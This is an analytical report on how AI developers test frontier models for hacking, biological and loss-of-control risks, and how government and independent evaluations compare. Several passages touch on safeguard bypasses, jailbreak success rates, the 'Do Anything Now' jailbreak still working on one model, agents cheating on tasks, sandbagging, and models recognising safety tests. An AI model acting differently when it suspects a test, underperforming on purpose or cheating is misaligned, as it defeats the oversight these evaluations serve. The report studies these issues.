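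But there are good reasons to trust the hacking scores. CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. It also reported findings unflattering to American companies: V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

The best check is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. CAISI had independently found the same match. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag is shrinking. The two agencies work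 closely together, but UK AISI has no instruction to track American leadership, and its conclusion does not emphasize American dominance.

UK AISI probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It also found them cheaper to run than Opus 4.6. One long attack attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

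### Who has agreed to early testing

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Microsoft and xAI are thus the only developers with weak or partial ties to the safety community known to have such an agreement.

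The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Serious capability tests need this access. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased.

No published results for a Microsoft or xAI model are known to have come from these agreements. The public therefore knows more about CAISI's tests of Chinese models, whose developers signed no agreement, than about its tests of Microsoft's and xAI's models. Secrecy is defensible when a test reveals how to build a weapon or exploit an unfixed flaw, and it makes companies more willing to cooperate. But it also makes an agreement, like a private test, weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone has examined a model.

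By late June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews, and the administration was pressing it by email (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, citing the *New York Times*). The quotation in the title of Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) suggests that an agreement may have been close. It is unclear whether Meta has signed since. Meta had already paid outside evaluators to test Muse Spark, so it probably hesitated over the government's role rather than outside testing in general.

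It is also unclear which developers with weak ties to the AI safety community have agreements with UK AISI. Mistral said state authorities had red-teamed Large 4 but didn't say which ones.

### The government stops a release

American reviews are officially voluntary, but two government actions in June 2026 made them look less optional. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

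The order followed a test in which researchers at Amazon, another developer, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. CAISI tested Anthropic's new safeguards before the models returned. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers called them "extraordinarily strong", as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

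A second developer avoided such an order by cooperating early. It showed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which doesn't name the company.

The episode gives developers a stronger reason to accept early testing. Refusing had seemed to carry little risk, but now a company could lose a product overnight over a weakness that an early test might have caught. The threat is less certain than it looks, though. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented for the department to treat an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and the department had held for years that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has sued. Export controls also work poorly against Chinese developers that publish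 their weights outside the United States, so the pressure falls mainly on American companies.

The US administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking ability in August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The National Security Agency has a key role, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). By 10 September the White House still hadn't published the framework (CBS News 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). If a developer with weak ties to the AI safety community joined, outsiders therefore couldn't tell how thoroughly its model had been tested.

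### Three independent programmes

Private evaluators publish more, but much of what they measure is something other than capability.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform comes closest to a dangerous capability test. It tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and uses a risk index to track the overall danger. In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index of any model had risen over the year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

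The separate scores are more informative than the index. On Cybench, the best result rose from 25% to 40% in a year. Four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Safeguards lagged behind. On one set of harmful biology requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests. The platform provides a public record on biology for DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, which haven't produced one themselves, although it relies on existing question sets rather than uplift trials or new weapons tasks.

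The index is harder to interpret because good refusals can offset dangerous capabilities. GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk scores in every area despite being among the most capable. The scores of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose early and then fell for hacking, biology and chemistry. A falling index is good news about a closed model, but the capability score is more important for open-weight models.

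Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* mostly covers safeguards and behaviour. By early December 2026 the company had published reports on 78 models, using 17 benchmarks whose questions it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Its biological and chemical benchmarks measure how often a jailbreak succeeds on a single attempt. In the biological benchmark, jailbreaks succeeded in 2.9% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. A separate benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This is relevant to loss of control, but it is a tendency rather than an ability.

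Gray Swan also runs public contests. In November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. Among the ranked models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break, at 11.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. Even a low rate can be worrying, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, 25 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. In practice skill matters a lot, since only about a quarter of the contestants broke anything.

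Gray Swan's results measure resistance to misuse rather than capability, and that resistance can fail. UK AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The results therefore complement a capability test but can't replace one.

Neo Research, a Singapore evaluator, looked at whether models recognise that they are being tested. It adapted an Anthropic test that puts a model in fictional situations that threaten its goals or continued operation. The Next Web reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at nearly 80%, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

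DeepSeek's low score isn't reassuring either, because the researchers attributed it to weaker reasoning. In its written reasoning, V4 Pro did sometimes recognise the fiction. If that explanation is right, the problem will grow as the models improve.

The Next Web describes the score as covering both recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it. The first doesn't necessarily lead to the second, and Apollo Research couldn't establish that it did for Muse Spark. A model that identifies a shutdown scenario as a likely test can easily behave well in it, but it would have to fail on purpose to distort a hacking score. Neo's result is therefore a stronger reason to doubt tests of loss of control than to doubt CAISI's figures for exploits.

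### Whether outside tests change what developers do

Outside tests can partly replace a developer's own. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI's scores were especially useful to anyone judging the danger. But CAISI published them three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, when nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. Government testing is getting faster. CAISI's first results on DeepSeek R1 came eight months after the model's release, while its results on Kimi K3 took a week and came before the weights were released. Still, only the developer can test during training, when it can still change what the model learns.

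DeepSeek is the clearest case of a developer that seems to have changed little after an outside test. CAISI published the 94% jailbreak figure in September 2025. The following year, Neo found that "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak, still worked on V4 Pro, though it failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6. The tests differed, so they don't rule out some improvement, but DeepSeek would probably have fixed such a well-known weakness if it had taken the first finding seriously.

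Five weeks after CAISI reported on its tests of GLM-5.2, Z.ai changed its practice and delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The report may have contributed to the delay, since it showed Z.ai that foreign governments were watching its models' hacking ability. But Z.ai's own evidence of GLM-5.3's progress could explain the delay by itself.

Of the developers with weak ties to the safety community, Moonshot is the most likely to have responded to a published result. It released the K3 weights despite the governments' joint assessment in July, but by October it had filtered K3.1 Pro's training data to limit the ability they had tested. Three months is enough time to change the later stages of training. But Moonshot isn't known to have credited the governments' tests, and growing public concern about AI hacking could also have led it to filter the data.

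Anthropic's response to the Amazon finding is much easier to trace. It added safeguards, CAISI tested them, and the models became available again. But Anthropic has strong ties to the safety community, and it acted while a government order kept its two newest models off the market.

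## Comparing the developers and the limits of the comparison

METR dates the first safety framework, Anthropic's, to September 2023. OpenAI followed three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind eight months after. The table shows the same lag behind Anthropic, in months, for thirteen developers with weak or partial ties to the AI safety community. If a company has no framework, the lag runs to the last date for which there is evidence. "Promised" means a company has made a commitment but has no known test results.

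| Developer | First published test | First framework (months behind) | Domains | Elicitation | Outside testers | Link to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July 2023, in one sentence; uplift trials in July 2024 | February 2025 (17) | Chemical and biological, hacking, loss of control | Tools, repeated attempts, helpful-only model | Apollo Research, Irregular | Risk must be "moderate or lower" |
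| xAI | August 2025 | August 2025 (23), after a draft in February (17) | Chemical and biological, hacking, deception | Safeguards off in some tests | Mostly unnamed | Numerical limits until June 2026, unstated since |
| Amazon | 2025 | February 2025 (17) | CBRN, hacking, AI research | Filters on in some tests | Nemesys Insights, with reviews by METR | Result must be below a high threshold |
| Microsoft | None known | February 2025 (17) | Promised | Promised | Agreement with CAISI, no published results | Promised |
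| G42 | None known | February 2025 (17) | Promised | Promised | None known | Promised |
| NVIDIA | None known | By March 2025 (18 at most) | Promised | No commitment | None known | Promised for development |
| Naver | None known | 2024 (4 to 15) | Promised | No commitment | None known | Promised |
| Cohere | None known | By March 2025 (18 at most) | Mostly everyday harms | No commitment | None known | None |
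| Mistral | October 2026 | None by October 2026 (37 or more) | Hacking | Reduced-moderation version for red-teamers | Unnamed companies and state authorities | None visible |
| Z.ai | February 2026 | None by June 2026 (33 or more) | Hacking | Maximum reasoning effort for GLM-5.3 | None for GLM-5; selected partners for GLM-5.3 | Two-week delay for GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot | October 2026 | None known | Hacking | Comparison with an unfiltered version | UK AISI and CAISI for Kimi K3 | Filtered training data, no threshold |
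| DeepSeek | None known | None by June 2026 (33 or more) | None known | None known | CAISI, after release | None known |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | None by June 2026 (33 or more) | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The lags are of limited use for comparing developers. Five companies, counting xAI's draft, have the same 17-month lag because they were meeting the deadline in the Seoul Commitments. Framework dates are also a poor guide to when or whether a company tests its models. Meta ran its uplift trials seven months before it had a framework. Naver had a framework before Meta did but has no known tests, and Microsoft has had one since February 2025 but has no known test results. Z.ai and Mistral published hacking scores 29 and 37 months after Anthropic's policy, without having a framework.

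### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral each got an F. The institute chose these nine companies mainly for their models' rankings on a public leaderboard, their continued investment and their region. It did not grade Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA.

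The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The grading scale is meant to be absolute. Risk assessment has six indicators: dangerous capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review of a company's own tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. In this area, a C means partial assessments with uneven elicitation and little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

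The grades fit the published record well, but they depend on which model the institute picked. Anthropic, for example, had run two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, but the experts considered its successor, which had none. No company had an uplift trial for the model picked for it or an independent review of its tests, so two of the six indicators did not separate the leaders from the rest.

The evidence on Meta is also inconsistent. In its summary, the institute praises Meta for rewarding people who find flaws related to catastrophic risk, but the evidence sheet for the experts describes a programme limited to privacy and security problems. Small differences in grade, such as the one between Meta and xAI, therefore deserve less weight than the large gap between the leaders and the companies graded F.

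### Scoring frameworks on 65 criteria

A more detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers only what companies promise, not their model cards or test results. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are split into four equally weighted groups, which are risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. Each score runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and commitments worded with "may" score lower than those worded with "will".

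| Developer | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 | Framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | D- | 16% |
| G42 | Not graded | 24% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | Not graded | 18% |
| NVIDIA | Not graded | 16% |
| Magic | Not graded | 11% |
| Naver | Not graded | 10% |
| Cohere | Not graded | 8% |
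| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | F | No framework |

The two measures differ most on Google DeepMind. It shares the top grade for risk assessment, yet its framework scored below Meta's and G42's. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to its more explicit threat scenarios and monitoring commitments, and to Google DeepMind's discretionary wording. G42's high score needs a caveat because the researchers, as they disclose, worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework.

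Weakly tied companies scored highest on their rules for deciding whether to release a model, where Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft all received 75%, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. Scores for describing elicitation methods varied more. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. This is roughly the pattern to expect if weakly tied companies were copying the others, since a decision rule is easier to copy than a testing method, though Microsoft scored 75% for what it wrote about both.

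Overall, the three strongly tied companies averaged 29% and the other nine averaged 16%. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because only 3 of the 220 possible three-company groups average 29% or more. But this doesn't show that ties to the safety community caused the difference.

### What a natural experiment needs

The ideal test would assign safety advisers to AI companies by lottery. Nobody will do that, so the next best option is a natural experiment, an event that exposes some cases and not others almost at random. In the classic example, from London in the 1850s, the physician John Snow compared households supplied by two water companies, one of which had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. Both companies had pipes in the same streets and served rich and poor alike. Cholera killed far more customers of the company that still drew dirty water, which pointed to the water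 as the cause.

Snow's comparison worked because a household's water supplier was mostly unrelated to the other things that affected its risk of cholera, and because most customers of the cleaner company weren't drinking their neighbours' water.

Comparing AI companies with strong and weak ties to the safety community doesn't isolate the community's influence. Companies with strong ties also tend to have the best models and plenty of money, which makes the community's influence look larger than it is. The spread of the community's benchmarks, pledges and ideas for laws to companies without ties has the opposite effect.

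### Distance from the frontier

Most developers with weak ties to the AI safety community have less capable models than the leading developers, so they have less reason to test for dangerous capabilities. This capability gap could produce much of the pattern in both tables even if ties had no effect. The bias makes the community's influence look larger than it is.

One remedy is to compare companies when their models had similar abilities instead of on the same date. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allows such a comparison because UK AISI and CAISI each found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks. Anthropic had run two uplift trials with Opus 4.6. One examined whether the model could work as an expert creative biologist, and the other had specialists with PhDs work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2 and is not known to have tested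 it on biology. The two companies' testing therefore differed even though their models were equally good at hacking.

Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 are not a perfect match. Opus 4.6 may have been well ahead in biology, where Anthropic ran its trials. It also came out first. By the time GLM-5.2 was released, attackers could already try to misuse models that were at least as good, so Z.ai could argue that its model added less risk. A developer that trails the leaders can make this argument for testing less even when its model is just as dangerous in absolute terms.

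### Size and legal exposure

Thorough testing is expensive, and few companies could pay for an uplift study like Amazon's, which had nearly 800 participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are rich, so comparing them with Mistral or Cohere partly measures the effect of wealth and again exaggerates the safety community's influence.

But wealth clearly isn't enough to ensure extensive testing. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA can all afford any test on the market, yet their published testing ranges from extensive at Meta to none known at NVIDIA. G42 is far smaller than NVIDIA, but Stelling and colleagues rated its framework, which it wrote with SaferAI's help, more highly than NVIDIA's.

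Differences in legal requirements can bias the comparison in either direction. California's SB 53 requires similar disclosures from Anthropic and xAI. If the law makes xAI publish tests that it would otherwise have skipped, the gap between the two companies shrinks, and the safety community's direct influence on Anthropic looks weaker than it is. Comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek may overstate that influence, because DeepSeek's home regulators don't require tests for frontier risks and some of the gap may come from this difference in law. The Future of Life Institute gives its experts a summary of China's rules to make the grading fairer, but this can't separate the effect of law from the effect of ties to the safety community.

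### Open weights

Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all release the weights of leading models, while the three strongly tied companies keep theirs closed. Few developers break this pattern, so it's hard to tell whether weak ties or open weights explain a lack of testing.

A company that plans to release a model's weights has a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities, since a worrying result could force it to cancel the release. Meta first found high risk after it had closed its weights. To the extent that openness discourages testing, the comparison overstates the safety community's influence.

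But openness can also encourage testing. Critics of open weights gave Meta a reason to run the Llama 3 trials, and Reflection AI tested Beam for biological risk before releasing it. Amazon allows a cleaner comparison of open and closed models, because it has released Ergo's weights but keeps Nova closed. Amazon's ties to the safety community, its framework and its lawyers are the same for both models. If it publishes much weaker tests of Ergo than of Nova, openness would be a likely reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss would allow a similar comparison at a company with strong ties.

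### Companies choose their own ties

A company whose leaders worry about catastrophe will probably hire safety researchers, invite outside evaluators and run dangerous capability tests. Its ties to the AI safety community and its testing then both result from that worry, and the ties themselves may do little to increase testing. Anthropic is the extreme case, because its founders already had these worries when they started it.

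The record on the White House pledges has the same problem. Wang and colleagues credited only five of the sixteen signers with reporting safety evaluations by the end of 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose only other member at the time was Microsoft. Comparing five of six members with none of the ten non-members may overstate the effect of membership, because companies that already tested their models, or planned to, had the most reason to join.

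Self-selection usually exaggerates the influence of ties to the safety community. But if a company recruited advisers because critics had attacked its weak testing, it would have both ties and poor tests, which would make the advisers look less useful than they were.

### Influence that reaches everyone

The safety community's work also changes what companies with weak ties to it do. xAI's first model card used the community's biology questions, and its 2026 framework takes its list of main risks from a European code that members of the community helped write. Even Z.ai, a Beijing company with few known ties to the community, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey.

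Because of this spillover, comparing companies understates the community's influence. Suppose the community's work raised a tied company's testing by 30 points on some scale, while free benchmarks, pledges and laws raised every other company's testing by 20 points. The gap between them would be only 10 points, a third of the effect on the tied company.

No developer is free of spillover from the AI safety community. DeepSeek comes closest, since it never signed the Seoul Commitments and has published no dangerous capability tests, but it signed the Chinese industry pledge, whose text borrows from those commitments. Looking at an earlier period doesn't solve the problem either. In 2023, companies without ties were less exposed to the community's ideas because there were fewer shared benchmarks and no binding rules on frontier risks. But their models were also much weaker, which gave them less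 reason to test.

### What outsiders can measure

Both the grades and the comparison table rely mostly on what companies publish. For six weeks after Grok 4's launch, xAI's entry for published tests would have been blank, although its adviser said the company had run tests. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had done its final round of safety evaluations on the released version of GLM-5. It published no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether those evaluations covered dangerous capabilities.

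Companies with weak ties to the AI safety community probably look worse than they are because they do some testing privately. Chinese developers have political reasons to keep quiet about dangerous results, and a European company can report to the AI Office instead of the public. Companies with strong ties withhold results too, but they publish enough to show that they test. The more unpublished testing the other companies do, the more the comparison exaggerates the community's influence.

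Scoring companies on their written frameworks creates a different error, because a company can write a good policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which launched Grok 4 without a model card.

Most of the graders, including the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and METR, belong to the AI safety community. The institute's panel includes Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI; Robert Trager, who works with the Centre for the Governance of AI; and David Krueger, who initiated the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk. The institute chose panel members without conflicts of interest, but they may still share an outlook.

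Cohere's case shows how graders' outlook can affect a score. Its framework explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because, Cohere says, research on these dangers is still immature. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave it no more than 10% for explaining which risks it excludes. They may have found the explanation too thin, but graders who shared Cohere's doubts might have given it a higher score. This kind of bias rewards companies that share the community's views, which makes the link between ties to the community and good testing look stronger.

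The institute's assessment isn't simple favouritism, though, since no company got more than a C+ for risk assessment and one of its experts called the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow". Its reviewers also criticised OpenAI because outside testers finished only after staff were widely using the model. Meta reported that its testers had finished before its own staff were doing so.

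The grades also go out of date quickly. The June cut-off came before Mistral announced outside red-teaming of Large 4, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and Moonshot filtered its training data. All three companies have weak ties to the AI safety community, so relying on the July grades now would exaggerate how much those ties matter.

Finally, the comparison covers only sixteen companies, the thirteen developers in the first table and the three leaders. Even if each of the five confounds (distance from the frontier, size and legal exposure, open weights, self-selection and spillover) had only two levels, they would combine in 32 ways, so at least half the combinations would have no company in them. For example, there is no small, strongly tied developer with open weights and weak models to compare with Mistral in its early days. The companies also copy one another, so they provide fewer than sixteen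 independent pieces of evidence. One unusual company can therefore change the result, although the small sample doesn't bias it in a particular direction.

### Better designs

Legal thresholds offer one way to separate the effect of law from other influences. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Companies just above that threshold should resemble those just below it in most respects other than their legal duties. If the companies just above it published much more testing, the law would be the likely cause.

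Too few AI companies are near the threshold for this comparison to work well, but some of them train many models. A researcher could instead compare one company's models above and below the law's other threshold, 10^26 training operations. Anthropic kept publishing system cards in 2026 although most of its new models fell below that number, so it evidently publishes them without being required to. Meta would be a more useful case. If it published thorough tests only for models above the threshold, the law would be the main reason it published them. Meta would first have to disclose its training compute, though. Researchers would also need to check for models that fall just below the threshold, since a company can choose to stay below it.

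Borrowed wording can help identify spillover, because it shows where a company's ideas came from even when the company has no visible ties to the AI safety community. The best clues are details that two companies are unlikely to have invented separately. Anthropic promises to seek outside views on its "capability and safeguards assessments", and G42 uses the same phrase in a similar promise. Naver commits to repeating its evaluations every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Anthropic also combines a fixed interval with a measure of growth, though it measures computing power. A list of risks that includes bioweapons is much weaker evidence, because anyone worried about catastrophe would include them.

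Tracing text can't establish why a company wanted a policy or whether it ran the tests. It may also overstate the safety community's influence, because two companies with similarly worded policies might both have borrowed from an older standard.

Comparing a company with itself over time holds more of the other possible causes steady, such as its country, its founders and much of its culture. The institute's rankings seem to allow this comparison. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 xAI ranked fourth, just behind the three leaders, followed by Z.ai and then Meta. By July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. Meta had gained safety staff and xAI had lost some, so these changes fit the idea that safety staff matter.

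But some of xAI's fall has nothing to do with its testing, because the measurements changed too. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the survey. The institute also added two indicators on current harms, an area in which xAI failed, and missed the loss-of-control tests of Grok 4.20.

Following one commitment through successive documents avoids some of these problems. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included example limits on hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded them, and that the final framework in August had no such limits. The draft didn't cover Grok 4, so xAI didn't break a promise. Still, loosening the policy just after releasing a more capable model doesn't fit well with the view that rising capability makes companies more careful.

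### Meta before and after the Scale AI recruits

Meta is the best candidate for a study of one company because its ties to the AI safety community changed partly as a side effect of its commercial deal with Scale AI. Scale's safety researchers arrived in the summer of 2025, between the releases of Llama 4 and Code World Model.

| | Llama 4 | Code World Model | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
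| Safety staff from Scale AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed |
| SB 53 in force | No | No | Yes |
| Published dangerous capability tests | Described without scores | Detailed results | Detailed results, including loss of control |

Comparing Llama 4 with Muse Spark would be nearly useless because everything in the table changed between them. Llama 4 and Code World Model are much easier to compare, since both were released with open weights, after Meta had its framework and before SB 53 was in force. Code World Model was a fairly small research model for programming, so greater danger is unlikely to explain its fuller results. The new staff are a plausible explanation, since they had been at Meta for only a few months before the release but had enough time to run existing tests and write up the scores.

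Other reasons are also plausible. Meta had published its Llama 3 trials in detail a year before the recruits came, so the thin reporting on Llama 4 may have been a lapse that the company would have corrected anyway. Publishing results for a research model also carried little commercial risk. European rules for AI developers took effect in August 2025, although a model this small probably fell below the threshold at which they require safety tests.

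A second comparison is between different dangers at the same company, Meta. Better models, more money and the switch to closed weights should have encouraged Meta to test for every kind of catastrophe. The recruits should have made the most difference to testing for loss of control, the danger most closely associated with the safety community. Meta expanded its chemical and biological testing between Llama 3 and Muse Spark, but it had already tested extensively for these dangers with Llama 3, and it dropped the human uplift trial. For loss of control, it went from no published tests to experiments on sandbagging, limits on AI research ability and an outside evaluation by Apollo Research.

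The law could explain some of that difference, because the new rules name loss of control. Comparing Meta with Microsoft helps to estimate how much. Microsoft faced the same Californian and European rules and added loss of control to its framework in early 2026, but it set no threshold for the risk and has no known published tests of it. If Meta would have done the same without its recruits, the law explains why Meta added the new heading to its framework, and the recruits explain why it ran the tests.

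Comparing Meta with Microsoft to judge the effect of Meta's recruits from the safety community requires a big assumption, that the companies were otherwise similar. Meta's models became much better at working as agents over the same period, which gave it a reason to test for loss of control regardless of whom it hired. This would make the recruits look more important than they were. Microsoft mostly builds smaller models and may have felt less need to test. It could also have hired people from the safety community without outsiders noticing, which would make Meta's recruits look less important than they were.
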